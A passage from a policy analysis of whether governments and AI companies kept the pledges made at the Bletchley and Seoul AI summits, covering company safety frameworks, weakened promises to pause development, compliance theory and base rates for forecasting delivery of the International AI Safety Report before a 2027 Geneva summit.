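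Several organisations have checked who published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, graded the first 16 signatories just after the deadline on whether they had met every component of the pledge. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* only lists who has published a framework and does not judge its quality. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) looked at all 20 signatories. The Future of Life Institute covers only the developers in its index, and its count changed between *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) and the 2026 edition.

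| Count | Date | Signatories covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | 16 | 10 had not met every component, and 6 received an F |
| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* | November 2025 | 20 | 8 had not published, including all 3 Chinese companies |
| METR | December 2025 | 20 | 12 had published, 2 had published something narrower, 6 had published nothing |
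| Future of Life Institute | November 2025 | 6 | All 6 had published |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | 7 | 5 had published |

Most of these figures are consistent. Meta has a framework on METR's list but fell short of the Midas Project's higher standard. METR's two borderline cases are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

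The only real conflict between the sources concerns Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute listed the company's framework as published in its 2025 record but as unpublished in its 2026 record. The earlier entry was probably a mistake, because METR and the study of Chinese policy both found no framework.

The figure of 12 out of 20 somewhat overstates what the pledge achieved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted frameworks before Seoul, so only 17 signatories still had to produce one, and nine of those did. The number does not seem to have grown since, as researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI still counted 12 companies in March 2026. Mistral may have written a framework, because it has signed the EU's code and must supply one to the AI Office, but the Future of Life Institute found nothing published.

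Several companies expanded or updated their frameworks as the European and American rules approached. The later versions are therefore poor evidence that the Seoul pledge worked, because the companies would have needed something similar anyway.

### What is in the frameworks

A company could meet the deadline with a very thin document. The most detailed check on this is the audit by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. They explained each of the 780 scores and quoted the framework so that readers could check their judgment.

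Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 51%. This makes the low marks harder to excuse, because others in the same young industry have already adopted these practices. The gap was widest on governance. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive with specific responsibility for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

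The audit has limits as a test of the pledge. SaferAI's own staff developed the ideal framework on which the criteria were based, and the companies at Seoul had not promised to manage risk as nuclear plant operators do. Stelling and colleagues also assessed companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short framework would do badly.

Company practice is harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute's index lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's entry is based on its own answers to a survey, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies say about themselves.

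### The promise to stop

The most demanding Seoul commitment was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep its risks below the thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the 12 frameworks and lists conditions for halting development and deployment among their common features. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision. Several also measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let them all lower their standards together.

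No company is known to have released a model after finding that it exceeded the company's own threshold and lacked adequate safeguards. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results themselves.

Anthropic has also shown restraint. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, as its policy required. In 2026 it restricted Mythos and released the safeguarded Fable 5 to the public instead. The restriction shows that a company can hold back a dangerous model, but it is doubtful evidence that the framework works, because Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its policy that February.

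On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the frameworks. In earlier versions, Anthropic made what it called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the new version drops this language. Some safeguards that Anthropic had promised to adopt on its own, including protection against theft by foreign states, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

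Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies did not clearly show that it was high.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

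An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models, though it mostly judges its own progress.

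Still, they thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model would have visibly breached the old policy. Under the new one, the company could attract much less attention by publishing a report that admitted the risk was too high and explained why it was going ahead anyway. They also worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

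By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute is a campaigning organisation and grades companies partly on whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, but Williams and Freund, who are fairly sympathetic to Anthropic, describe the same change at that company. Anthropic has since revised its policy several times, reaching version 3.4 according to METR's *Published company policies*.

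It is debatable whether weakening the promise breaks the Seoul commitments. The companies had agreed that their "approaches" might evolve with the science, provided they explained the changes publicly. Anthropic explained its changes at length, and if the promise to stop was merely one approach to managing risk, the company was entitled to replace it. But that reading leaves very little of the companies' commitment not to develop or deploy a model, and few people who heard it at Seoul would have expected an exception for competition. It is fairer to say that these companies withdrew much of the promise before anyone could see whether they would keep it.

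In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or halt frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three companies would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that each could verify. None has specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

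## Why the report was delivered

Bengio's report and the pledges to test and limit AI came out of the same summits, and many of the same governments supported both, so general goodwill cannot explain why the report did better. There are six more specific explanations. The British government was responsible for the report and paid for it. The writers could do their work even if no rival country or AI company changed what it was doing. A summit set the deadline. Only the Chair could block the text. Everyone would have noticed if no report had appeared. The promise cost the other signatories almost nothing.

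The report met all six conditions, so we cannot tell from its success alone which of them mattered. The other pledges help, because each met only some of the conditions. A 1990s debate among political scientists and lawyers about why governments keep their treaties also helps.

### Promises that are easy to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that governments mostly do what their treaties require, but doubted that this was good evidence of a willingness to cooperate. Governments seldom spend much time negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they have promised little. The paper compares this to a school board member who hears equally few mistakes from her district's orchestras, which have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and from those in a district without cuts.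 She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to compare treaties by their depth, meaning how much a treaty changes what states would have done without it. They used a simple model to explain why deeper treaties are harder to keep. In the model, two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. Both gain from the deal, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariffs high while the other cut. As the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the benefits. A country will keep its word only if it would lose at least as much from the other's retaliation as it could gain by cheating. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation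 is not enough for a cut of more than about 37%.

Downs and colleagues drew their historical evidence mainly from arms control and trade. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union left room for nuclear arsenals to grow by 50–70%, close to what both sides had planned anyway. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious and had the most violations of any arms control agreement. The Japanese warship Yamato, for example, was 95% heavier than announced. Downs and colleagues admitted exceptions, such as the deep cuts in nuclear missiles around the end of the Cold War, which had no enforcement provisions. But they suspected that the collapse of the Soviet system explained these cuts better than the treaties did.

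By this standard, the promise to produce the report was very shallow. Britain had commissioned Bengio by the time it issued the Chair's statement, so it was promising work it had already begun. Each of the other governments only had to nominate an expert. None of them could gain much by breaking the promise, so nobody had to threaten them with punishment.

The report is also a poor test of the theory, for the same reason. Downs and colleagues were writing about treaties that require states to give up something they would rather keep, such as tariffs or weapons. They conceded that their argument "fizzles" if the temptation to cheat matters less than game theorists think. Governments had little reason to cheat on a scientific report, so its delivery does not show whether they would keep a harder promise without enforcement. But the warning about easy music still applies to anyone who takes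 the report as a sign that they would.

### Failures without bad faith

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) had taken a more generous view of governments. They thought states rarely set out to break a treaty, and more often fall short because the wording is unclear, they lack the money or skill to do what they promised, or the necessary changes take longer than critics expect.

Chayes and Chayes did not claim to have proved that governments usually comply, and doubted that anyone could. Iraq had invaded Iran and Kuwait but had always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and they saw no obvious way to score that record. The same problem arises with the AI pledges, since a promise by 20 companies could count as one case or as 20. But Chayes and Chayes thought it sensible to start by assuming good faith, because states choose which treaties to sign and generally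 feel obliged to obey the law. Reconsidering old decisions also takes time and effort, so officials tend to carry on with what they have agreed. The legal argument is of little use here because the Bletchley texts are not binding, but the argument about officials fits the report well, since stopping would have required a new decision once Britain had a chair, staff and a timetable.

Capacity matters most when a government's promise depends on other people's behaviour. Governments sign treaties to reduce sulphur dioxide, but the pollution comes from power stations and cars, so each government has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them. The British government could produce a report with its own staff and a contract, but to get unreleased models tested, it needed companies, most of them American, to hand the models over.

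Yet a government can fail to produce even a simple document. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its members to report every year how much of these chemicals they consume. After four years, only about half had fully complied. Most of the rest were developing countries, and most of those could not comply without technical help. Chayes and Chayes found that states were generally bad at filing such reports, because their officials lacked either the skills or the interest. So the fact that Bengio's report was only a document does not fully explain its success.

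They also defended shallow agreements as a way to begin. The first ozone convention, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later governments agreed on a protocol to halve consumption of the main chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out. Downs and colleagues were less impressed, because most of the early cuts came before the protocol was ratified, and they cited research suggesting that polluters had been willing to make them anyway. AI has not yet had a comparable sequence. Agreeing on the thresholds planned at Seoul would have been a natural next step after a scientific report, but governments do not appear to have done so.

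### What the two arguments predict

The companies' promise to stop if a model proves too dangerous is the best evidence for Downs and colleagues' argument. It was the deepest of the pledges, since a company that kept it might lose its market to a rival, and nobody could punish a company that broke it. At least four leading companies have weakened it. An Anthropic executive said that competitors were "blazing ahead", which is roughly the reason the tariff model would suggest.

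Lack of capacity is a less convincing explanation for this. Chayes and Chayes point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Similarly, any company can refrain from releasing a model. Anthropic also said that its capability levels had proved ambiguous and that a single company could not implement some safeguards alone. Chayes and Chayes take these kinds of excuse seriously, and they may well be true. But a company that wants to loosen a promise has reason to stress them, so its statements are not enough to establish its motives.

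The pledge on government testing better fits the argument of Chayes and Chayes, who warn that a snapshot of compliance can mislead because large changes take time. Britain got little access to unreleased models in the first six months, but two years later the American government had agreements covering most of the leading American developers, so a judgment at six months would have been too pessimistic. However, the American government seems to have acted for its own national security reasons, so this is better evidence that governments' interests can come to match a promise than that they felt bound by it.

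The theory of easy promises has trouble explaining the Seoul thresholds. The ministers had only to develop proposals "for consideration", which would have required little sacrifice and bound nobody. One could reply that they saw the proposals as a first step towards real limits and preferred not to take it. That may be right, but almost any document might lead to something more demanding later, so counting this as depth makes the theory hard to test. Chayes and Chayes have a simpler explanation. The ministers had not specified who would write the proposals or what form they should take, and it is technically difficult to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

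### A deadline is not enough

Ministers had mentioned the thresholds and the final version of Bengio's report in the same statement, and both were due before the Paris summit in February 2025. Only the report appeared, so a summit deadline is not enough to get something written.

The report had a chair, paid writers and a staff whose job was to finish it. Responsibility for the thresholds was spread over 27 governments and the EU, none of which could complete the work alone. The thresholds also needed a place on the agenda of the next summit, hosted by France, but the French organisers had other priorities, such as the future of work and culture. According to RUSI, a leaked draft of the summit statement contained no firm commitments and barely alluded to the aims of Bletchley. Bengio's report was discussed in a back room and received less attention as a result, but it had already been out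 for nearly two weeks.

Events do seem to affect when a document is published. The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024, in time for the British government's own end-of-December deadline, but the government published it in late January, shortly before the Paris summit. Officials may have treated the summit as the real deadline, or they may have needed the time to prepare the text for publication.

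The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also published its work around major meetings. Xinhua reported that the panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened five days later. In September the panel published its first brief, in unedited form, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. But Bengio's two Key Updates came out in late 2025 with no summit to prepare for, and nobody had promised them at Bletchley. Events probably have more influence on when such documents are published than on whether they are published.

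Fear of an obvious failure may also have helped. Chayes and Chayes quote the legal scholar Robert Hudec on the early years of the postwar trade agreement, the GATT, when many of the officials at its meetings had drafted it themselves. For those officials, he wrote, breaking the rules "could not help being personally embarrassing". Bengio and the ministers who had announced his report were in much the same position. The missing thresholds embarrassed nobody in particular, and few people seem to have noticed them. The non-profit Partnership on AI undertook to track past and future summit commitments only after the New Delhi summit, in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about responsibility, because a failure is much easier to see when everyone knows who is responsible for it.

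### Twenty companies with the same task

The companies' safety frameworks are the most similar to the report in form. Each was a document with a named author and a date, no outsider could block it, and the company could write it without changing its behaviour. Only 12 of the 20 companies published one, and some of those were late, which suggests that these conditions were not enough to ensure delivery.

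That is not much better than the reporting record under the Montreal Protocol. Unlike many of these companies and countries, the British government was working on its own idea. It had chosen the chair and hosted the summit partly to improve its standing in the world. A company that signed at Seoul may have wanted mainly to be on the list, and those that published nothing seem to have faced few consequences. Chayes and Chayes found that reporting on the ozone chemicals improved once the other parties needed the figures and worked hard to get them. This suggests that the priority people give to a document matters as well as their ability to write it.

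The report's record is better than that of the frameworks, but luck could account for some of the difference. If the British government had been only as reliable as the companies, with a 60% chance of meeting each summit deadline, and the three deadlines had been independent, it would still have had about a 22% chance of publishing all three long reports in time. The deadlines were not really independent, because the same chair produced each report and could build on the one before, so the true chance would be higher.

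### Two changes of government

In July 2024, between the interim report and the first full edition, Labour won the British general election and Sunak left office. The report had been his proposal, and the new government could easily have let it lapse. Instead, the technology department signed its first published contract with Mila in August, and Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, co-wrote the foreword to the full edition. The government also kept Bengio on for another edition and more than tripled the value of the Mila contract for it.

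The new government did not treat all AI policy this way. By February 2025 it had reportedly delayed the regulation that Kyle had promised before the election, and that month it declined to sign the Paris summit's final statement. *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, called the refusal to sign the biggest surprise, although the United States did not sign either.

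This comparison is useful because much else stayed the same. The same government, with the same technology secretary, continued the report while delaying a law that would have constrained companies and might have annoyed Washington. The law's greater drawbacks can explain the difference, as can the fact that the report needed nobody else's cooperation. Britain's capacity and general interest in AI safety cannot, because they were the same in both cases. Sunak's personal ambition may have mattered at the start, but the report evidently did not depend on it afterwards. Inertia among officials may also have helped, although the larger contract suggests that ministers actively supported the report.

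The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, withdrew before the 2026 edition, but the edition still appeared before the New Delhi summit. This supports the view that the report asked very little of the other governments. Their support made it more credible, but Bengio did not need any particular government's support to finish it.

It is less clear what would have happened if the United States had been able to veto the text. There is no sign that it tried to stop publication, and it may have left partly because it could not block the report. The Paris statement suggests how negotiation might have changed the report. According to a Times article cited by RUSI, the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk or the environmental effects of AI. Even so, other governments issued a statement without the American and British signatures. The Chair's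 authority may therefore have done more to protect the report's content than to ensure its publication.

### The account from Oxford

People close to the summits have given more credit to the series itself. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) counted the report among the summits' early achievements, which they attributed to the series' "unique format, regular schedule, and ability to secure concrete commitments". In their view, regular meetings kept up momentum and gave participants a reason to follow through, while attention from heads of government encouraged companies to take safety more seriously.

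Bengio, Kwan Yee Ng (one of the writers of the interim report) and Yi Zeng (then China's nominee to the advisory panel) are among the memo's co-authors. Their involvement gives them inside knowledge but also an interest in presenting the summits as a success. The memo notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation, so parts of it may not reflect Bengio's own opinion.

The main weakness of the account is that the thresholds failed even though they came from the same summit series, with the same format and schedule. The memo also came out in January 2025, before the deadlines for the thresholds and the company frameworks had passed. At that point there was enough evidence to judge how good the summits were at obtaining promises, but much less on whether anyone would keep them.

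They acknowledged that the successes might also be due to "determined efforts" by the leaders of the host countries, and that the series relied heavily on each host's ability to organise complex events quickly. This observation fits the evidence better. A pledge that passes from one host to the next is vulnerable because the new host may not care about it. The report was protected because its staff stayed in London and Montreal while the summit moved from Seoul to Paris and then to New Delhi.

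The follow-up memo by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), again including Bengio, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, is more critical. In July 2026 they argued that informal structures, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat were limiting the summits' long-term effect on policy, and called for a more durable secretariat and coordinated agendas. The contrast between the report and the thresholds supports their argument.

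The series has also become much larger, which they see as a possible threat to sustained work on frontier AI. Indian officials expected 250,000 people at the New Delhi summit and its exhibition. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the summit would be "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. The summit's size did not appear to affect Bengio's second edition, because the writers had finished it before the summit began.

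### Comparing the cases

The table applies the six explanations to the main pledges and to the UN panel's preliminary report. "Yes" means the condition held. The entries are judgments, and some are debatable. For example, a company framework is easy to write but may become difficult to comply with.

| Case | One body responsible for each product | No rival had to change course | Event fixed the date | No outsider could block it | Failure easy to see | Cheap for signatories | Outcome |
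|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published before each summit |
| UN panel's preliminary report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published before the UN dialogue |
| Company safety frameworks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 of 20 published |
| Seoul thresholds | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Apparently not kept |
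| Promise to stop | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Weakened by at least four companies |
| Government testing | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly kept |

The promise on thresholds had a low cost and a fixed date, and the promise to stop had a single responsible body, but these conditions were not enough to get either promise delivered. The three cases that met all six conditions did best, though the frameworks show that meeting all six does not guarantee success. The UN panel's report shows that the responsible body does not have to be a national government.

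Government testing met none of the conditions and still did better than the thresholds. It had no deadline to miss, and by 2026 the American government wanted the tests for its own purposes. The British government also had its own reasons for wanting the report. This suggests a seventh explanation, that a pledge does well when someone able to carry it out would want to do so anyway. Such a pledge is close to what Downs and colleagues mean by a shallow promise. This explanation is hard to test, because the best evidence that a government wanted to do something is often that it did it.

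These cases are not enough to distinguish between several of the original explanations. Wherever one body was responsible, no outsider could block the result, so either condition could explain the delivery. The pledges that took little to fulfil were also the ones that had a date and required no rival to change course. Bengio's ability and reputation may also have been a cause, and the UN panel is little help in ruling this out because he co-chairs it.

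Comparison with the IPCC, the climate panel, helps to separate the effect of making someone responsible for a report from the effect of giving governments no veto over it. Governments have to approve the IPCC's summaries, but it has a standing organisation to produce its assessments and has published them since 1990. A veto evidently slows a report down, but it need not prevent publication when someone has the job of producing the report.

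## What the case says about other pledges

The pledges from Bletchley and Seoul are too few to give a reliable success rate, so a forecaster needs a larger reference class, which is a group of past cases similar enough to a new one to learn from. The share of those cases in which the pledge was kept is called the base rate. The largest record of summit promises covers the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the G20, which adds China, India and other large economies. Researchers at the University of Toronto have graded G7 governments on their promises since 1996 and G20 governments since 2008.

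### How the Toronto researchers keep score

After each summit the researchers pick some of its pledges and grade every member on each one. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) converts an average score S into a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1), so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

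Average compliance looks high. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit at Évian, puts the G7's all-time average at 78%. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) puts the G20's at 71% for 2008 to 2024. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) found an average of 80% for the G7's 2025 summit in Canada, down from between 90% and 96% at the previous four summits.

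The 80% average is higher than the share of promises that governments fully kept, because partial compliance counts as half. A government that started everything and finished nothing would score 50%. Of the 160 grades in the Kananaskis report, one for each of eight members on each of 20 pledges, 106 (66%) are for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and nine for failure. *AI for global governance* (Rapson and Kirton, 2024) found much the same over a longer period, with members fully meeting 62% of G7 commitments and 54% of G20 ones. These lower figures are the better starting point for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a report will appear.

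Britain does better than most. It fully kept 16 of the 20 Kananaskis pledges and failed none outright. The American record is more erratic, with scores of 27% on the pledges from the G20's 2024 summit in Rio and 73% on those from Kananaskis. Joe Biden's administration agreed to the Rio pledges two months before it left office, while Donald Trump's agreed to the Kananaskis ones. The two sets of pledges also differed in content, but the gap is a reason not to apply a country's long-run average to promises that a new government has inherited, such as the American ones made at Bletchley and Seoul.

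### Dates, named bodies and strong verbs

Rapson and Kirton found that naming a date in a G20 pledge was associated with 40% lower compliance, naming a sum of money with 55% lower compliance, and using stronger language with 37% higher compliance. These are presumably changes in the odds, since some of the other effects they report exceed 100%. If so, a date would lower an average G20 pledge's chance of full compliance from 54% to about 41%. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, an earlier study by Kirton and Rapson, used 5,407 grades on 277 pledges and found smaller effects in the same directions, with compliance 15% lower for a date and 12% higher for stronger language.

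A promise with a deadline is harder to keep, as Kirton and Rapson point out, and one without a deadline can never be late. Deadlines therefore need not make governments less reliable, even if dated promises are broken more often. The clearest failure in the history of Bengio's report was a missed calendar deadline, the end of 2024.

Short deadlines may help. *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton and Cormier, 2015) reviews studies of health pledges in which a deadline of a year or less was associated with higher compliance and a longer one with lower compliance. Those studies covered only 30 to 35 pledges each. The Toronto researchers' rulebook, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), counts "by the next summit" as a short deadline, which is nearly the wording of the Bletchley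 statement.

The evidence on named bodies is mixed too. Compliance with health pledges was higher when they named the World Health Organization and lower when they named some other international organisation. When climate pledges named the UN's climate secretariat, Canada complied more and the United States complied less. None of this tests the Bletchley arrangement very well, because a passing reference to an organisation in a communiqué is much weaker than a named chair with a staff and a government paying for them.

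Specific wording seems to help in some fields, as Kirton lists it among the features that go with compliance on health and on reform of the international financial institutions. The choice of verb may be more useful to a forecaster, because it can show who intends to do the work. In the coding manual, "will" is a strong verb, "agree" is a weak one, "support" only sometimes counts as a commitment and "welcome" never does. By these rules, Britain's promise at Bletchley that it "will stand up the Secretariat" was strong, and the other countries' agreement "to support the development" of the report was weak. In the British summary of the summit, those countries only "welcomed" the initiative, which does not count as a commitment.

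The lowest-graded promise made at Kananaskis was to write a document. The leaders said they would develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals with industry, international organisations, Indigenous peoples, unions and several other groups. A year later, no member had fully complied and three had failed outright; the average score was 31%. Like the Seoul thresholds, the roadmap had many participants and no named author. Forecasters should therefore not assume that every promised document will be easy to deliver.

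In Rapson and Kirton's models, the characteristics of summits and pledges, together with economic conditions, account for only 7.3% of the variation in G7 compliance and 8.3% in the G20. Some effects change sign between the two groups. For example, pledges on international cooperation did much better than average in the G7 but worse than average in the G20. A separate machine-learning model predicted compliance with 86–88% accuracy, but that figure may be inflated if grades for the same pledge appeared in both the training and test data. The wording of a promise should probably change an estimate of compliance by a few percentage points, and knowing who is paying for the work by much more.

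### Objections to the scores

An early study of 209 economic and energy promises that G7 leaders made between 1975 and 1989 gave an average score of about +0.31. Kirchner (2016), in *The G20 and Global Governance*, reports this as a compliance rate of one-third, while Kirton and Cormier report it as 66%. The lower figure is probably the better reading. Kirton and Cormier call a later researcher a "harder marker" for giving −1 to a country that did nothing, which implies that the early study gave such a country 0. A government that ignored all its promises would then score 0, which the Toronto formula would convert to 50%.

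Kirchner also doubts that compliance matters much. He compared countries' G20 compliance scores for 2008–13 with an index of economic freedom from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Countries that did well on the index in 2008 later complied more, but those that complied more did not improve on the index afterwards. He concluded that cooperation is a symptom of good domestic policy, not a cause. The index mostly measures free-market policies, and many G20 pledges have little to do with these, so the comparison may have missed improvements elsewhere. Still, the Toronto researchers do not claim to have shown that summits change what governments do, and Kirton and Cormier make "only a weak causal claim". This is less of a problem for a forecaster than for a diplomat, because a forecast that a government will keep its pledge can be correct even if the government would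 have acted anyway.

A more serious problem is that the researchers do not choose pledges at random. They graded 20 of the 148 from Kananaskis and 13 of the 174 from Rio. They look first for importance and balance across subjects, but according to Wu and Kaur, members must also be able to comply with a pledge "to some degree within a year". That rule excludes some of the hardest promises.

Burton (2016), in *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?*, tested whether the choice of pledges affects the scores. A pledge counts as more ambitious the more it commits a government to results beyond its direct control, such as faster growth, rather than to steps it can take itself, such as spending more on aid. Over 108 pledges, Burton found a correlation of −0.78 between ambition and compliance. This is suspiciously strong, because it would account for about 61% of the variation, while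 Rapson and Kirton's much larger models account for less than a tenth. The figure would be less surprising if it came from the averages for six summits that Burton also compared. By contrast, *G7 France* reports that 17 more ambitious pledges on macroeconomic policy averaged 88%, against 81% for the rest.

### Promises chosen because they are easy

Governments choose what to pledge before any researcher sees the pledge. In *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, Tørstad and Wiborg studied all the national pledges under the Paris Agreement. They argue that governments unsure of how much they can deliver promise less, because they fear the embarrassment of falling short. As Tørstad and Wiborg expected, the ambiguous pledges were also less ambitious.

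The G7 and G20 offer similar examples. Dobson's *G7 France* found that high compliance on development consistently came from low-cost actions within the leaders' direct control. The G20 Research Group judged most of the 195 commitments from the 2025 Johannesburg summit to be weak, largely promises to continue what members were already doing. Such promises still count as commitments under the Toronto rules, and a government can keep them without changing what it does.

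The base rate of 62% therefore applies to the sort of promise governments choose to make. Campaigners also want promises that governments have avoided, such as a binding limit on the training of AI models. Governments may have avoided these because they did not expect to keep them, so it would be a mistake to apply the 62% rate to them. If a government did make such a promise, a forecaster would need to find out what had changed before estimating the chance that it would be kept.

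People who write forecasting questions also seldom ask about promises that are certain to succeed or have already failed, so the pledges forecasters see have less certain outcomes than average. That is a reason to move a high base rate some way towards 50% before looking at the details.

### Five successes or one

A forecaster could also estimate a probability from the report's own record. Bengio's team has produced five publications since Bletchley. If every success rate between 0 and 100% seemed equally likely before the first publication (a uniform prior), then after s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

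For five out of five, the rule gives 6/7, or 86%. This is the average of all possible success rates p, with each weighted by p⁵, the chance of five successes in a row at that rate. The average works out to 1/7 divided by 1/6. The rule never reaches 100%, because a team with a true success rate of 80% would also succeed five times in a row about a third of the time.

The arithmetic is sound, but someone has to decide what counts as an attempt.

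| What counts as one attempt | Record | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Each publication | 5 of 5 | 6/7 (86%) |
| Each long report due before a summit | 3 of 3 | 4/5 (80%) |
| Each British decision to pay for the work | 2 of 2 | 3/4 (75%) |
| The whole programme | 1 of 1 | 2/3 (67%) |

The 86% figure depends on the publications being independent, which they were not. They had the same chair and funder, and each could reuse material from the one before. Once the team had shown with the interim report that it could finish a document, the later ones added less and less information. They also provide little evidence about the most likely cause of failure, which is that ministers stop paying and so end every later edition at once.

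Another flaw in counting publications is that the two Key Updates, which nobody had promised at Bletchley, were counted only because they appeared. A forecaster who had expected another in the autumn of 2026, a year after the first, would now record a miss. That would make five out of six, which gives 75% under Laplace's rule of succession.

Treating the series as one programme with one producer avoids the false precision, and 67% is probably closer to the truth for a forecaster who knows nothing else. But it is too low given that the team has met a summit deadline more than once. The count of funding decisions is the most useful of the four because funding is the step most likely to fail.

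None of these figures applies to a behavioural pledge. The rule assumes that the next attempt resembles the earlier ones, but a scientist finishing a report is in a different position from a company deciding whether to hold back a profitable model while its rivals release theirs. Five more editions of the report would not make the company more likely to hold back its model. A better way to judge the pledge is to start with what the company would gain by breaking it and who would find out.

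Even among pledges to produce documents, the delivery rate depends on who has to write them. Of the 20 companies that pledged to publish safety frameworks, 12 did, which suggests a rate of about 60% for firms that sign a collective promise to write something. For joint documents without a named author, the two examples are the Seoul thresholds and the minerals roadmap. Both failed, so the same rule gives a rate of 25%. The true rate is probably higher, because these two cases come to mind precisely because they failed.

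### A forecast for Geneva

The next test for the series is the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. The Swiss announcement lists safe use of AI among the priorities but does not mention Bengio's report.

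The question is whether a third full edition of the International AI Safety Report will be public before the summit opens. Earlier disputes over the interim report and the moving summit dates show which points the resolution criteria need to settle:

- The complete English text must be freely available on the report's official website or a government's by the end of 20 June 2027, Geneva time.
- The publishers must present it as a new full edition in the series, whatever its title. A Key Update, a summary or a version labelled "interim" does not count.
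- A new chair, host or funder makes no difference.
- A report by the UN's scientific panel counts only if its publishers also present it as the next edition of this series.
- The deadline stays the same if the summit moves.

The answer is yes only if somebody pays for the edition, somebody leads it, and the team finishes in time. It is easier to estimate the probability of each step separately, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and then multiply the probabilities.

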